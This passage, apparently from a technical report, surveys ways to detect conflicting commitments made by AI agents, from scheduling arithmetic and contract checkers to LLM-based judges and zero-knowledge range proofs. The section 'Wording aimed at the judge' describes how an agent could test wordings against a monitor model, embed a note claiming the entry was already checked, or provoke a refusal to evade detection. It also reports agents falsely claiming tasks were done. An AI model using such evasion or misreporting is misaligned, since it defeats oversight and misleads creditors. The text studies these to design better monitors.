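Any two of the agent's three 40-hour promises to B, C and D fit into 100 hours, but all three together do not. Checking every group of three promises would catch this conflict, but checking groups up to any fixed size can miss conflicts that only appear in larger groups. For example, if the agent makes 101 promises of one hour each, any 100 of them are compatible but the whole set is not.

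Comparing pairs of conditions can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the agent promises 40 hours to B if the price rises, 40 to C if demand rises, and 40 to D if exactly one of the two rises. Any two of these conditions can hold together, so a monitor that checks only pairs might report that the agent could owe 120 hours. But D's condition fails whenever both others hold, so the agent never owes more than 80.

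A monitor avoids both errors by testing the whole set of promises at once. If the promises conflict, the monitor can remove them one at a time and repeat the test, leaving out each one if the rest still conflict. The remaining promises form a minimal conflicting group, meaning that removing any one of them would end the conflict. Creditors need this list more than a bare warning because it shows whose promises conflict.

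Comparing pairs is enough when every promise lists particular hours, as with the numbered hours that make slashing possible.

### Promises that a program can check quickly

When promises only use up a quantity such as machine-hours, checking whether an agent can keep them takes only addition. The promises conflict if, in some possible state, the hours due exceed the capacity. Often a monitor doesn't have to check each state, because if all the live promises total no more than the capacity of 100 hours, no combination of conditions can cause a conflict. If every combination of conditions is possible, this total is exactly what the agent would owe in the worst case. If some conditions exclude each other, the monitor counts only the largest promise from each such group. For example, an agent that promises B 70 hours if it rains, C 60 hours if it doesn't, and D 20 hours in any weather would owe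 at most 70 + 20 = 90 hours.

These shortcuts fail when conditions overlap in complicated ways, as in the price and demand example. The monitor then has to search for the worst state. That search may be as hard as satisfiability, but the monitor no longer has to run a second search inside it.

The hours may also fall at different times of day. Cumulative scheduling adds up the demand at each moment and compares it with the capacity at that moment. *Commitment Management Through Constraint Reification*, by Chalmers, Preece and colleagues, combines this technique with a method that gives each requirement a variable showing whether the plan meets it. A program can then compare plans that drop different commitments, which may differ in value. This helps the agent choose what to give up, as well as detect the conflict.

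Simple deadlines can also be checked efficiently. Suppose C's job on machine 7 will end no earlier than 10:00, B's job takes three hours and can't start until C's has ended, and the agent has promised B its results by 12:00. Each fact limits the gap between two points in time. Adding these limits gives 13:00 as the earliest finish, an hour after the promised time. A standard shortest-path method finds every contradiction of this kind, and doubling the number of events multiplies its running time by at most about eight.

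Checking is much harder when the agent has choices. If it may run ten jobs in any order, there are 3,628,800 possible orders. Well-designed programs can skip most of them, but no known method is fast for every such schedule.

### Contracts with several parties

Some conflicts appear only after the parties have acted in a particular order. *An automatic tool for checking multi-party contracts* (Bonifacio and Della Mura, 2018) presents RECALL, a program that looks for these conflicts. It takes a contract written in a formal language, with clauses for what each party must, may and must not do. It then builds an automaton, a map of the situations the contract can reach, with an arrow for each set of actions the parties might take. Each situation is labelled with the duties and prohibitions then in force. RECALL reports a conflict if, for example, one party is both obliged and forbidden to do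 the same thing.

One contract checked with RECALL covers a sale involving a buyer, a seller, a bank and a carrier. After the buyer has paid the bank, the seller has to hand the product to the carrier and pay the shipping costs. The carrier must then deliver the product, but its own rules forbid delivery until the seller has paid for shipping. RECALL found that if the seller hands over the product without paying for shipping, the carrier is both obliged and forbidden to deliver it. In the corrected contract, the carrier has to deliver only after the bank tells it that the seller has paid, and RECALL found no conflict.

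Bonifacio and Della Mura argue that nobody can split such a contract into two-party contracts without losing information, because one pair's duties depend on what another pair has done. That supports keeping the promises in one record. But the number of possible actions grows quickly. RECALL distinguishes actions by sender and receiver, so with four parties and three kinds of action, there are 4 senders × 3 kinds of action × 4 receivers = 48 possibilities. Since several can happen at once, they form 2⁴⁸ − 1 combinations, about 281 trillion. The program skips combinations irrelevant to the clause at hand.

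To test how this scales, they generated 100 random contracts of each size and ran them on an ordinary computer with 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Parties | Kinds of action | Sender–action–receiver possibilities | Unfinished checks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 960 | 13 |
| 8 | 20 | 1,280 | 25 |
| 15 | 10 | 2,250 | 36 |
| 18 | 10 | 3,240 | 81 |

Adding a party takes more computation than adding an action, since each party can be both a sender and a receiver. Most of the finished checks in the smallest group took less than 30 seconds, while some in the largest took up to 15 minutes. The tests measured how often the program finished but not how often it was right, and they used random contracts, which may not resemble real ones.

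A log with thousands of agents is far beyond this size, but its monitor has an easier task because it needs to compare only one debtor's promises at a time, and many of those need only arithmetic. RECALL's approach would suit the smaller number of deals in which the order of events matters. However, its users list incompatible actions in pairs, so they can't directly state that three 40-hour orders are too many.

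### "I will if you commit to"

A commitment can be conditional on another commitment. Suppose the agent will commit 70 hours to B if B commits to pay $700, and B will commit to pay if the agent commits the hours. Both want the deal, but if each waits for the other's commitment to take effect, neither commitment ever will. Computer scientists call this circular waiting a deadlock.

The two texts also allow both commitments to be live, so the log needs a rule for choosing between the outcomes. The agent and B could sign one entry that takes effect only when both have signed. Alternatively, the log could treat a circle of promises as live once it contains every promise needed to meet all the conditions. A monitor has to apply the right rule, because B's 70 hours already count against the agent's capacity under the second rule, but under the first they count only once both have signed.

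*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) gives the example of two party guests, Baldo and Carla, who will each come only if the other does. Either both come or neither does, so a monitor would have to check both outcomes against their other promises. In another version, the host and the two guests talk separately in pairs, and each pair agrees to come. Each pair then has a commitment, but the three have none as a group. The logic represents this as a triangle with three edges and no interior. Similarly, three log entries, each signed by a different pair, would not amount to one promise by all three.

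Some circular sets of conditional promises cannot all be kept. Suppose one data centre promises to open on Friday if and only if a second one does, and the second promises to open that day if and only if the first does not. Whatever they do, one of them will break its promise. Each has made only one promise, so a monitor that checks each debtor separately would find no conflict.

### Programs that read each other

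In program equilibrium, which Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each party avoids circular waiting by committing to a program that can read the other party's program. Suppose two data centres can each share spare machines with the other. If both share, each gains 3. If neither does, each gains 1. If only one shares, it gains 0 and the other gains 4. Without commitments, each does better by not sharing, whatever the other does.

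Now each submits a program that shares if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise doesn't. When both submit this program, the texts match and both share. If one submits anything else, the other's program doesn't share, and the one that switched gets at most 1 instead of 3, so neither gains by switching. An append-only log suits this arrangement because each side has to see the exact text that binds the other, and equal hashes would show that the texts match. The rule is brittle, though, because an extra space in one program stops the sharing.

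Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet generalised the idea in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010). Each of two players chooses a commitment device from a fixed list, and each device specifies an action for every device the other player might choose. Because these responses are settled in advance, the commitments are not circular. They proved that, in equilibrium, the players can reach any pair of average payoffs the game allows, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent.

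That includes very uneven deals. One data centre could commit to sharing only half the time if the other always shares, and to never sharing otherwise. If the second accepts, the first averages 3.5 and the second 1.5, which is still better than the 1 the second would get by refusing. Conditional commitments can make cooperation stable, but they don't determine whose terms prevail, so each side has a reason to commit first.

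Comparing texts is easy, but no procedure can predict what every program will do. Suppose a monitor had a procedure that could always tell whether a committed program would ever promise C 60 hours. The monitor could then take any program P that makes no promises and write a new program that runs P and, if P finishes, promises C 60 hours. Applying the procedure to the new program would reveal whether P ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program, so the monitor's procedure can't exist either. Rice's theorem extends this result to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs.

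Two programs that predict each other by running each other have a related problem, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end. Oesterheld has proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. Each run has some chance of ending the chain, so two such programs will almost certainly finish.

The impossibility result applies to arbitrary programs, but a log doesn't have to accept those. It could be limited to promises written in a simple language of conditions and amounts, or to programs that stop within a set number of steps and promise nothing if they reach the limit before finishing. A monitor could then in principle check every case, though there might be too many to check in practice.

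### Conflicts that almost never arise

Suppose the agent promises B 70 hours outright and promises C 60 hours if C's own data centre fails, which happens on one Friday in a thousand. These promises fail the general test because in one possible state the agent owes 130 hours. A monitor that reported every failed test alike would flag many backup arrangements, and readers would soon ignore it. But C wants the promise for that one Friday, so a monitor that dropped unlikely conflicts would leave C unprotected when its data centre failed.

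The size of the loss matters as much as the probability. If C could buy the 30 hours the agent would be short elsewhere for $10 each, its average loss per Friday would be $300 / 1,000, or 30 cents. If the shortage would instead cost C $2 million in lost business, the average loss would be $2,000. The monitor usually has no information about which of these applies, so it could report that the agent will be 30 hours short if C's data centre fails and let C, which knows its own losses, decide what to do. *Checking Correctness of Business Contracts* describes algorithms for a related decision, whether a contract made up of commitments is safe for a participant, given how the participant values the possible outcomes.

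It is less clear who should supply the probabilities. The agent has a reason to understate the risk. C knows its data centre best, but may not want to publish how often it fails. An outside monitor could use past records, but a thousand Fridays take about 19 years, so even a long record might contain only one failure or none. Independent forecasts do at least exist for weather.

The separate probabilities of two conditions are not enough to estimate how likely the promises are to conflict. Suppose the price and demand each have a 10% chance of rising, and the promises conflict if both rise. If the two are independent, the chance of a conflict is 1%. But if higher demand pushes up the price, they may nearly always rise together, and the chance of a conflict is then close to 10%. A monitor that multiplied the two probabilities would understate that risk about tenfold.

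The agent can remove some of this guesswork by stating which promise it will keep if both fall due. Günay and Yolum suggest such an order of preference for agents that can't fulfil all their commitments. If the agent wrote into its promise to C that B's 70 hours come first, C would know it could count on only 30 and could arrange the rest elsewhere. An agent might still overcommit deliberately, as airlines do when they overbook, but C could then set its price to reflect the risk.

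## Can language models judge whether two promises conflict?

A formal consistency test needs promises written as conditions and amounts, but AI agents mostly negotiate in ordinary language. A language model could translate their messages into that form or compare the messages directly.

### From a message to a comparison

Suppose the agent writes to C, "We'll give you priority access around Friday and use best efforts to get you 60 hours." To check this against the promise to B, a monitor's language model has to do four things:

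1. find the promise in the conversation
2. identify the debtor, the creditor, the action, the time and any condition
3. retrieve the agent's other live promises that may bear on it
4. judge whether the agent can keep them all

The model can miss a promise because agents often commit without using the word "promise". If the agent asks "Shall I hold 60 hours for you?" and C answers "Yes, please", neither message contains the whole commitment. "We should be fine for Friday" might be a commitment or only a forecast.

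Identifying the terms means settling details that the parties may have left open on purpose.

| Words | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Priority access" | C's jobs go to the front of the queue | The agent keeps machines free for C |
| "Best efforts" | The agent has to try to supply 60 hours | The agent has to supply 60 hours |
| "Around Friday" | Friday, give or take a few hours | Any time from Thursday to Saturday |
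| "We" | The agent's operator | The operator and a partner data centre |

Whether two promises conflict can depend on how their wording is read. If "around Friday" includes Saturday, the agent can supply C the day after it supplies B. If "best efforts" only requires trying, the agent might keep its promise to C and still deliver nothing. The text may also omit a condition that matters. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), AI agents that negotiated contracts left out contingencies they could have expressed in ordinary language.

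Retrieval fails if the model searches for "machine-hours" but B's contract uses the phrase "the Friday slot". *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of legal reasoning, includes mismatched terminology and conflicting deadlines among its types of contract contradiction. The model also has to establish that the promise to B is still in force, but the models that Wei and colleagues tested often misjudged who could release an agent from a promise.

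Even with the right texts, the model may read too much into them. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested several models on 580 contract-scenario pairs. Their most common error was treating a scenario the contract didn't address as one it ruled out. A monitor's model could make the same error by reading B's contract, which doesn't mention other customers, as a promise of exclusivity.

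### Finding the promises

Tang and colleagues built a checker to measure how often AI agents promise things they have no means of doing. A language model called the detector reads the user's message and the agent's reply. It lists every promise of later action, with who will act, what will trigger the action, when it is due, and what abilities it requires. The detector isn't told which tools the agent has, so those tools can't influence what it counts as a promise.

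Fixed rules then compare each promise with the agent's configuration. A language model does this only if the promise needs an unusual ability or the detector's confidence is below 0.5. Given another prompt, a language model answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether it declines the request, and a program combines the answers into one label.

Two people labelled 300 replies without seeing the checker's output. Both of them labelled 100 of the replies, which gave 400 labels in total. The checker chose the same label as the human in 77% of cases. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

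κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The checker scored 0.70 against the human labels, while the two people scored 0.94 against each other. The categories were therefore clear enough for people to apply consistently, but the checker applied them noticeably less well.

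When the detector found a promise in a reply, it was right 94% of the time, but it found one in only 69% of the replies where a person did. A search for conflicts must find both promises before it can compare them. If the misses are independent, the detector would find both in only about 48% of pairs (0.69 × 0.69).

Tang and colleagues reported that small models with no tools failed in 45.9% of responses. The models made promises they could never keep in 37.2% of responses and falsely claimed the task was already done in 8.7%. The checker tends to raise false alarms, but the rate for the small models would be at least 31.5% even if every disputed case were harmless. Having the model rewrite each flagged reply lowered the rate by 42.5 percentage points, although the same checker scored the rewrites.

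The detector's output matched an existing set of labels poorly. DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, labels utterances "commissive" if they commit the speaker to something. In a test on 300 utterances, half of them commissive, the detector found about 30 of the 150 commissive ones (a recall of 0.20) and flagged about 15 others (a precision of 0.67). Tang and colleagues had expected this, because DailyDialog's label also covers accepting or declining an offer and actions within the conversation. The result is weak evidence against the detector, but anyone who trains a monitor on an existing dataset has to check what its authors counted as a promise.

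In a harder test on real chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, people checked 49 promises that the detector had flagged as impossible to keep and confirmed only seven. Most of the others were in text that the user had asked for, such as a story or a draft email, or described what the chatbot was about to do in the same reply. Searching for phrases like "I'll" and "let you know" would have missed about 14% of the turns with flagged promises.

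### Contradictions in contracts, policies and specifications

Early benchmarks set an easier task than a monitor would face. ContractNLI (2021) gave models a non-disclosure agreement and a statement, and asked whether the agreement supported the statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. A monitor has to find both conflicting promises itself, and they may be in different documents. *LegalWiz* (2025) says most earlier work ignored contradictions between documents.

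Newer models find real contradictions, but most of the contradictions they report are not real. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the privacy policies of ten popular apps. Using two prompts each, the models reported 120 contradictions, of which 18 were real. Two older specialised tools found no real contradictions. With a short prompt, GPT-5.2 reported 44 contradictions, of which 9.1% were real. With a prompt that defined precisely what counted as a contradiction, it reported 19, of which 26.3% were real. One false alarm arose because WhatsApp's policy names an Irish company as the service provider in Europe but directs privacy questions to an American one.

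Requiring the model to justify its reports can help more than giving it a definition. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. They extracted 405 rules, which make more than 80,000 pairs. To avoid comparing every pair, they sorted the rules into 32 groups by topic and rank and gave each group to Claude Opus 5.

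When the researchers asked the model only to find conflicts, it reported 221, of which three were real. They then required it to describe a situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that no exception elsewhere resolved the problem. This time it reported 13 conflicts, of which five were real. One of the five was between a rule against changing anything the user didn't ask to change and a rule that code should run. Both apply when a user asks only for comments on a program that contains a syntax error. When the researchers instead put the whole document into a single prompt, the model reported 16 conflicts, all of them wrong.

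A monitor could demand the same, for instance by asking for an example of a Friday when the agent would owe B and C more in total than it has. However, nobody knows how many conflicts the Model Spec contains, so the study couldn't measure how many this method missed.

In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) planted 16 contradictions in four long documents, including a fund prospectus and a software licence, and measured the share that each model missed. In the licence, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration and another sent disputes over termination to a court in Tokyo. When one copy of a model read the whole document, nine of the ten model versions tested missed between 21% and 38% of the contradictions. When five copies each read different sections and combined their reviews, the same nine missed between 74% and 100%.

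This is a preprint by a single author, and the original instructions to the five copies named sections that didn't match the documents. Fukui corrected the instructions and repeated the test with one model and two documents. The detection rate still fell, from 87.5% with one reader to 15.0% with five. A monitor that gave B's contract to one copy of a model and C's to another would be prone to the same failure, so at least one copy has to read both contracts.

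### Half a million pairs

Suppose the agent sells computing for many data centres and has 1,000 live promises, which form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Suppose also that 20 of these pairs conflict, and that the monitor's model detects 90% of conflicts and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other pairs. It then finds 18 conflicts and raises about 499 false alarms, so only 3.5% of its alarms are real.

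The monitor can compare fewer pairs by first grouping promises by asset and date, since a promise about Friday's machines can't conflict with one about Monday's. If the 1,000 promises fall into 50 groups of 20, each group has 190 pairs and the total is 9,500. The table shows the results at this false-alarm rate and at a higher one.

| Pairs compared | False-alarm rate | Real conflicts found | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
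|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 499,500 | 0.1% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| 9,500 with the same asset and date | 0.1% | 18 | 9 | 66% |
| All 499,500 | 3.75% | 18 | 18,731 | 0.1% |
| 9,500 with the same asset and date | 3.75% | 18 | 356 | 4.8% |

The higher rate comes from *ConflictScore* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4-mini on questions with and without conflicting evidence. The model detected 90% of the conflicts, and 97% of the conflicts it reported were real. That precision is possible because, as the published rates imply, more than half of the test items contained a conflict. In the agent's case, only about one pair in 25,000 conflicts. Other datasets have a similar balance to the test set. One dataset used in *A transfer learning approach for automatic conflicts detection* (2025) contains 500,000 pairs of sentences about software, a third of them contradictory. A high score on such a dataset is weak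 evidence of how a model would perform on a log.

Sorting can also make the monitor miss conflicts. If the model assigns the right asset and date to 95% of promises, both promises in a conflicting pair end up in the right group only about 90% of the time. The monitor would then miss about two of the 20 conflicts because it would never compare those promises with each other. It could put a promise for "around Friday" in the groups for Thursday, Friday and Saturday, but it would then have to make more comparisons.

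The second row of the table is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1% after sorting. Sorting removes the easy pairs, such as machine-hours on Friday paired with a translation due in March. If all 499 false alarms came from pairs with the same asset and date, sorting would remove none of them.

### When judges disagree

Running several models, or one model several times, finds more conflicts but also shows that the judgments are unstable. Of the 18 real contradictions in the privacy policies, 15 turned up with only one combination of model and prompt. If Aryal and colleagues had counted only contradictions that two combinations agreed on, they would have kept three. A majority vote is a poor way to remove false alarms because it can also remove most of the real conflicts.

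Xie and colleagues ran their method five times and received 17 reports of 13 different conflicts. At least nine of the 13 must have been reported only once, which suggests that further runs might have found more conflicts.

In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on a related task. They had Claude Opus 4.7 check 13 engineering requirements for faults such as ambiguity, and compared its answers with those of human experts. Over 100 runs with the same instructions, it found between 13% and 50% of the faults, with a median of 33%. It wrongly flagged 11% of the items that had no fault. The model assessed each requirement separately, so the results don't directly measure conflict detection, but a monitor also has to notice when a promise is ambiguous.

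People also disagree about whether statements conflict. The two researchers who checked the reported contradictions in privacy policies initially agreed on about 90% of them. Some conflicts between promises will be just as debatable, whichever model is used.

### Wording aimed at the judge

A debtor that knows which model the monitor uses can test its wording on that model in advance. Suppose the model misses a given conflict 10% of the time, independently for each wording. If the debtor tries 20 wordings, the chance that the model misses the conflict in at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The debtor then sends C that wording.

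Using three models and raising an alarm if any of them objects would make it harder to find a wording that gets past the monitor. If the models' errors were independent, each wording would have a one in a thousand chance of getting past all three, and at least one of 20 wordings would succeed about 2% of the time. But models often make similar errors, and three models would raise more false alarms than one. Keeping the choice of model secret would also help, but then nobody else could repeat the monitor's check.

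The agent could also hide an instruction to the model in the promise itself, such as a note that the entry has already been checked, or add wording meant to make the model refuse to read the text. Xie and colleagues had to replace the names of OpenAI and its models in the Model Spec because commercial models often refused to analyse the original in depth. A monitor should therefore record a refusal as an unfinished check, not as a finding of no conflict.

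C limits how vague the agent can be, since C also has to accept the wording. A buyer that needs 60 hours has good reason to reject "priority access" and ask for a number. But that protection disappears if C knows it is buying hours that belong to B, because C and the agent then both gain from language the monitor can't interpret.

### Asking before accusing

If the agent lost its deposit whenever the model reported a conflict, nearly all the penalties in the first row of the table would be unjust. Slashing also requires a check that anyone can repeat with the same result, which language models don't offer. Tang and colleagues note that their judge model may give different answers to the same input, and that its provider could change or withdraw it.

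Asking an agent about an apparent conflict does much less harm than wrongly penalizing it. The monitor could write to the agent, "Your promises to B and C both seem to cover Friday. How many hours does each include?" If the agent signs an answer of 70 and 60, the monitor can add the numbers instead of relying on the model's reading. If the agent answers that C's 60 hours are on Saturday, C can see the answer and object.

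An experiment with Wikipedia supports using models in this way. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that takes a fact, searches the encyclopedia for passages that might contradict it, and shows them to an editor with an explanation. Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the assistant than with their usual tools. In a separate random sample of 700 facts, the assistant flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them.

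That is about one false alarm for every real inconsistency, which an editor can easily tolerate but which would be unacceptable if each alarm carried a fine. The best fully automatic system ranked an inconsistent fact above a consistent one 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An agent that received 499 mistaken questions would probably stop taking them seriously. The monitor could first ask about the conflicts that would leave a buyer short by the most hours, and ask about the rest only if it had time.

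### A summary next to the prose

Requiring a short structured summary with every promise could avoid much of this work. For C, the summary might list the asset as machine-hours, the amount as 60, the date as Friday and the condition as none. The agent and C would sign the summary together with the full text, and a program would add up the hours in all the summaries.

A language model would then only have to check that each summary matches its own text. For 1,000 promises, that means 1,000 comparisons instead of 499,500. Even with a false-alarm rate of 3.75%, the model would raise fewer than 40 false alarms, and the two parties to each promise could quickly settle them.

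The log would need a rule for which version prevails when the summary and the text differ. If the text prevailed, the agent could write 60 hours in the text and 10 in the summary, and the program would undercount. If the summary prevailed, C could claim only 10 hours, so C would have a strong reason to read the summary before signing.

Xie and colleagues argue against translating prose into a formal language, because the translation can lose defaults, exceptions and the difference between "may", "should" and "must". Their objection is strongest for a finished document that someone else has to interpret. The agent and C can decide what they mean while negotiating, and they would see an empty field if they had left out the condition or the amount.

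Some promises would still not fit. If C wants a place at the front of the queue rather than a fixed number of hours, the summary should record that, and the monitor should report the agent's total for Friday as a minimum. A language model can also help people repair conflicts that a program has found. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports two small exercises, each with a set of four structured rules. Users working by hand resolved two of the four rules in each set before time ran out. With a model's help, they resolved all four, in 12.5 minutes in one exercise and 25 minutes in the other.

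## Can conflicts be found without revealing what was promised?

A log that anyone can read reveals the terms of promises as well as the conflicts between them. If the agent publishes its promise to B, C learns what B paid, B's rivals learn that B needs 70 machine-hours on Friday, and later buyers can see that the agent still has 30 hours to sell. Some promises also contain personal data. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a trading agent that must show that a client's order is below a limit. EU data protection law allows only the processing that a purpose requires, and checking the limit doesn't require the exact amount.

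### What an encrypted entry still shows

The agent could encrypt each entry so that only it and the creditor can read it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a log of this kind for receipts. When an AI agent calls a service, the service signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it. Outsiders can't read the receipt, but they can read its header, which identifies the service and contains a hash of the token the agent used to identify itself. The same token always gives the same hash, so an observer can count the agent's dealings with each service and see when they happened.

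On a log of promises, these details could reveal a company's plans. A dozen new entries by a small data centre in one afternoon suggest that it has gained a large customer. Gopalakrishna gives a similar warning about limit checks, because a burst of them reveals that someone is trading.

Looking up entries leaks information too. If C asks for the agent's entries, the log's operator can guess that C is about to buy. Private information retrieval lets a reader fetch an entry without the operator learning which one. Figuera suggests it for a later version of the receipt log but expects it to add significant overhead.

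Encryption also stops monitors from doing their job, since they can no longer add 70 and 60.

### Why a hash does not hide a short promise

Publishing a hash of each promise lets readers detect exact repeats, as in registries that compare fingerprints of invoices. But readers cannot work out the total of "70 hours" and "60 hours" from their hashes, and "Friday" and "9 October" have unrelated hashes even if they mean the same day.

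Hashing also doesn't always keep a promise secret, because a rival can sometimes guess the text. Suppose a rival knows the standard wording of the agent's promises and tries every combination of 1 to 100 hours, 1,000 possible buyers and 500 possible prices. An ordinary computer can hash all 50 million texts within minutes. If one of the hashes matches the log entry, the rival knows the whole promise.

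Adding a long random number to the text before hashing it prevents such guesses. But two copies of the same promise then have different hashes, so readers can't even detect exact repeats.

### A coin that names whoever spends it twice

Cryptographers solved a version of this problem for digital cash in the 1980s. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) describes a coin that a bank can't trace to its owner if she spends it once. If she spends it twice, the bank can identify her. Shops don't have to contact the bank during a sale.

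The design splits Alice's account number into two halves, each of which looks random on its own. Suppose the account number is 1011 in binary. Alice picks a random number, 0110, as the first half. To get the second half, she compares the account number with the first half digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. Comparing the two halves in the same way gives back 1011.

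A coin contains many such pairs, each with fresh random numbers and sealed by hashes. When Alice pays, the shop picks one half of each pair at random and she reveals it. A second shop makes its own random choices, and wherever these differ from the first shop's, the bank receives both halves and can calculate the account number. With 20 pairs, the chance that two shops make identical choices is about one in a million. (The key-revealing signatures used with deposits rely on the same idea, that one answer is harmless and two give away a secret.)

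Alice could cheat by building the pairs from a false account number, so the bank has to check them without learning what the finished coin looks like. She prepares 40 sealed pairs and disguises them. The bank picks 20 at random for her to open. If those are all correct, it signs the other 20 unseen, and these become the coin. To be sure of escaping identification, Alice would have to falsify exactly the 20 pairs that the bank leaves sealed, and the chance of that is about one in 138 billion. If she falsifies only one pair, it goes unopened half the time, but the other 19 pairs in the coin can still identify her.

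Chaum and colleagues also found two ways to abuse the basic scheme. Alice can tell a second shopkeeper what happened in the first shop, so that both shops submit the same record. The bank then knows that one of them is lying but can't tell which, and can't trace the coin to Alice. Giving every shop its own fixed pattern of choices prevents this, if any two patterns differ in many places. The bank could also frame Alice, because it knows her account number and can forge both halves. In an improved version, she signs hashes of extra secret numbers when she withdraws the coin, and the bank can prove its accusation only by producing more of those numbers than she showed it then. A log of promises would need similar protection against a monitor that invents conflicts.

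### One tag for each asset

An electronic cash system has to identify anyone who spends a coin twice, because the shop doesn't know who the payer is. A buyer of machine-hours usually knows which agent it is dealing with, so it only needs to know whether that agent has already promised the same hours to someone else.

Private cryptocurrencies such as Zcash have a simpler device for this, called a nullifier. Each coin has a secret number, and a fixed formula turns that number into a tag. The payer publishes the tag with the payment, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the tag belongs to some coin on the ledger's list, which includes both spent and unspent coins. The proof reveals nothing else, so readers can't tell which coin it is. Spending the coin again would produce the same tag, and the network rejects any tag that has already been published.

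The same method would work for an asset that the agent may promise only once, such as an exclusive licence to a data set. The agent picks a secret number for the licence and gives a registrar a hash of it. When the agent promises the licence to B, it publishes the tag. If it later promises the licence to C, it has to publish the same tag, and C finds it already in the log. Outsiders see a number but don't learn which data set it concerns or who bought the licence.

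This protects C only if someone checks that the tag is correct, and no single party can do all the checking. The registrar has to make sure the agent doesn't register one licence under two secret numbers, which would give the licence two tags. Monitors can check the zero-knowledge proof, so the agent can't publish a random number as a tag. But the agent might use a valid tag from a different licence, and only C knows which data set it is paying for, so the agent has to prove to C privately that the tag belongs to that data set.

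A tag also needs a way to expire. If B gives the licence back, the agent can't promise it to anyone else without repeating the tag. B's signed release could let the agent register a new secret number for the licence, much as a payment in Zcash creates a new coin for the payee.

### Adding up hours that nobody can see

Tags don't work for an amount such as 70 hours out of 100, because the agent may make many promises from the same capacity as long as they fit. Readers need to add the amounts without seeing them. A Pedersen commitment makes this possible. (In cryptography, a "commitment" is a sealed value, not a promise.) To seal the value v, the agent picks a random number r and calculates

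C = gᵛ hʳ

in a system of arithmetic where powers are easy to calculate but nobody can in practice work backwards from a result to the powers. The numbers g and h are public, and nobody may know how to write one as a power of the other. Since any v could have produced C with a suitable r, C reveals nothing about v. But the agent can't later claim a different v, because it can't find the r that would fit.

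If readers multiply the sealed values for B and C, the exponents add up:

g⁷⁰ hʳ × g⁶⁰ hˢ = g¹³⁰ hʳ⁺ˢ

The result is a sealed 130, although no reader knows the number. Dividing g¹⁰⁰ by this result gives a sealed value of 100 − 130 = −30, the agent's remaining capacity. To show that it hasn't oversold, the agent has to prove that this hidden value is not negative.

A small example shows why it can't. The unit is ten hours, g = 2, h = 3, and each product is replaced by its remainder after division by 47.

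- The promise to B is 2⁷ × 3², which leaves 24.
- The promise to C is 2⁶ × 3⁶, which leaves 32.
- Their product is 24 × 32 = 768, which leaves 16. This is a sealed 13.
- The capacity is 2¹⁰, which leaves 37.
- Dividing 37 by 16 gives 17, because 17 × 16 = 272 leaves 37. This is a sealed −3.

In this arithmetic, exponents wrap around at 23, so −3 is the same as 20. The agent has to show that the hidden number is between 0 and 15, the range four binary digits can represent. It seals each digit separately and proves that each is 0 or 1 without revealing which. Readers then combine the four sealed digits, weighted 1, 2, 4 and 8, and check that the result is 17. The agent fails because four binary digits can't represent 20. With numbers this small, a larger excess could wrap around into the permitted range, but real systems use exponents of more than 70 digits, where no realistic number of hours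 is large enough to do so.

A range proof shows that a hidden number lies within a given range. Gopalakrishna measured two kinds on one virtual processor. Proving each of 32 digits separately took 749 milliseconds and produced a 28.3-kilobyte proof. Bulletproofs, a method that compresses the digits into one short argument, took 6.2 milliseconds and produced a 608-byte proof that a reader could check in 1.0 millisecond. In the trading example, the agent used a range proof to show that an order of $7.35 million was below a limit of $10 million. These times are negligible for a log that publishes every five minutes.

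Each promise also needs its own range proof. Otherwise the agent could log a promise of −30 hours to an accomplice and bring its total back down to 100. C has to check that its entry contains the right amount, which it can do if the agent privately tells it the 60 and the random number. C also has to multiply all of the agent's live entries, so it still needs a complete list of them, even though it can't read them.

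The answer reveals a little about other buyers' commitments. If the agent can't prove that C's 60 hours fit, C learns that other buyers hold more than 40. A rival could work out the exact number by asking for different amounts in turn, since seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find any number from 0 to 100. The agent should therefore answer only buyers who are ready to pay.

### What fixes the figure of 100

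The range proof shows that the promises fit within 100 hours, but it can't show that the agent has 100 hours. Gopalakrishna considers this gap a more serious limit on such systems than the resources the proofs require.

In Gopalakrishna's system, a central team sets and signs each limit, because a compromised agent could otherwise set its own limit too high to constrain it. The data centre's owner or an auditor could sign the limit on machine-hours. This limit doesn't have to be public, since the auditor can sign a sealed 100 and readers can divide that by the sealed total.

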